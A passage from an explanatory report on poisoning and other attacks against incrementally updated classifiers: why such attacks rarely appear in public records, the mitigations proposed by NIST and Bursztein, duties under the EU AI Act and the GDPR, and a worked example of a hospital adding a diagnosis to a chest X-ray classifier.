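An empty public record could be compatible with hundreds of attacks, because an attack is recorded only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. As an invented example, suppose there are 500 attacks on class-incremental classifiers in a year, operators recognise 5% of them, and 4% of those become public. The expected number of public cases is 500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1, and the chance of seeing none is about 37%.

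Attacks are hard to recognize because they can look like ordinary faults. One participant in the 2022 survey described something like poisoning in a malware classifier. A single malware family had become so common in the training data that the new version performed worse than the last. The cause turned out to be a badly configured filter. An operator could just as easily mistake the effects of a poisoned update for forgetting or drift (a gradual change in the data).

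Reporting is also patchy. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compare nine collections of AI incidents and find that most rely on media articles, with few reports from the affected organisations. They expect this to change once reporting becomes mandatory. But their proposed definition of an AI security incident requires actual harm, so foiled attempts like those on Gmail might still go unrecorded. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, could collect only 32 AI security incidents, and published cases often lacked crucial details about the company and the application.

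The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that sophisticated attacks on old classes are rare. This is plausible, because outsiders have little access to many systems, and a fraudster who can succeed with a wig has no reason to learn gradient-based methods. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that such attacks would fail, and it is almost no evidence about membership inference, which needn't cause any error that an operator could notice.

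### Guidance and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy also lists possible mitigations for each kind of attack, but following it is voluntary. In an earlier edition, NIST warned that there was no robust assurance that the available defences fully mitigate the risks, and the trial results are consistent with that warning.

Bursztein gives more specific advice, which is that operators should limit how much of the training data any small group can supply, compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same inputs, and not release a version that fails on a fixed set of carefully checked examples. If 900,000 honest users each report one email and a spammer reports 100 from each of 1,000 accounts, the spammer supplies 10% of the reports. Limiting each account to two reports cuts that share to about 0.2%. But Bursztein warns that such limits encourage attackers to buy more accounts.

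Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. If a system continues to learn after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs. The article also calls for measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Grosse and colleagues call that qualification crucial because not every attack is possible against every system. The article doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks.

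The Act as passed in 2024 would apply these requirements to the high-risk uses it lists, such as certain biometric systems, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. On either timetable, Article 15 doesn't yet bind the maker of a medical classifier in December 2026.

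The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 5 contains three principles that matter here:

| Principle | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Personal data must be correct for their purpose, and the organisation must take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors | The operator stores a steered answer as a fact about somebody |
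| Integrity and confidentiality | The organisation must protect data against unauthorised use and accidental loss or damage | An attacker changes stored labels or copies the replay buffer |
| Storage limitation | The organisation may keep data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires | Old photographs stay in a backup after the operator stops needing them |

Accuracy in this sense describes information about a person, whereas a classifier's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. A classifier with 95% accuracy can still put a false statement in somebody's file. Khan and colleagues' attacks on handwritten digits broke none of these principles, because they involved no false record about a person and no disclosure.

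Under the GDPR, an organisation must also normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning that a security failure has led to the loss, unlawful alteration or disclosure of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice doesn't have to be public. This duty would often cover the theft of a replay buffer of medical images, but it might not cover an adversarial example that left every stored record unchanged.

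### A hospital adds a diagnosis

Suppose an EU hospital uses a classifier to sort chest X-rays into 20 diagnoses, including tuberculosis. In March the hospital adds sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can look similar on an X-ray. The update uses 500 images of the new diagnosis, 50 of them from a partner clinic, and a replay buffer of 2,000 old images.

The hospital first has to establish who is responsible for the update. Article 15 applies mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. If the provider planned for new diagnoses and documented them in the original assessment, adding one needn't count as a substantial modification. If the hospital itself makes a substantial change that the original assessment didn't cover, it may take on the provider's duties once the Act's requirements apply.

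The partner clinic's images deserve the most attention. A label check would miss X-rays of tuberculosis that someone there has labelled as sarcoidosis, so a second radiologist could review all 50 images without seeing the labels. The hospital should also record who supplied each image and find out where any pre-trained network came from. Adversarial examples matter more if outside doctors can upload images to the classifier than if only the hospital's own scanners can send them.

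Storage limitation applies to the replay buffer. With 20 diagnoses the buffer holds 100 images of each, and with 21 it holds 95, so 100 old images are no longer needed there after the update. The hospital should delete these from the buffer and its backups unless it has another lawful reason to keep them. An image without the patient's name is still personal data if the hospital can link it to the patient. The hospital may keep separate test images and the previous snapshot to check the update, but it needs to justify that purpose, restrict access and set a deletion date.

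Before release, the hospital can run the new version alongside the old one without showing its answers to doctors. Some changes from "tuberculosis" to "sarcoidosis" would be improvements, because the old version could not answer "sarcoidosis". The hospital therefore needs to compare the changed answers with laboratory results. If the new version changes confirmed cases of tuberculosis to "sarcoidosis", the hospital should hold back the release, whether the cause is forgetting or an attack.

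Suppose the hospital misses the problem, and a doctor accepts the classifier's false diagnosis of sarcoidosis for a patient with tuberculosis. The patient may get steroids, a common treatment for sarcoidosis that can make tuberculosis worse. The patient's file now contains inaccurate personal data, which the hospital must correct even though nobody outside the hospital has seen it. If April's update uses the doctor's diagnosis as a training label, it also trains the classifier on the error. The hospital can reduce this risk by training only on diagnoses that a laboratory test or an independent reading has confirmed.

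If a thief copies the replay buffer, the hospital has failed to keep its patients' data confidential, even if all the classifier's diagnoses are correct. It would probably have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and the patients too if the risk to them is high. Testing the classifier's answers would never reveal this theft, so the hospital also needs to log and review who opens the buffer.
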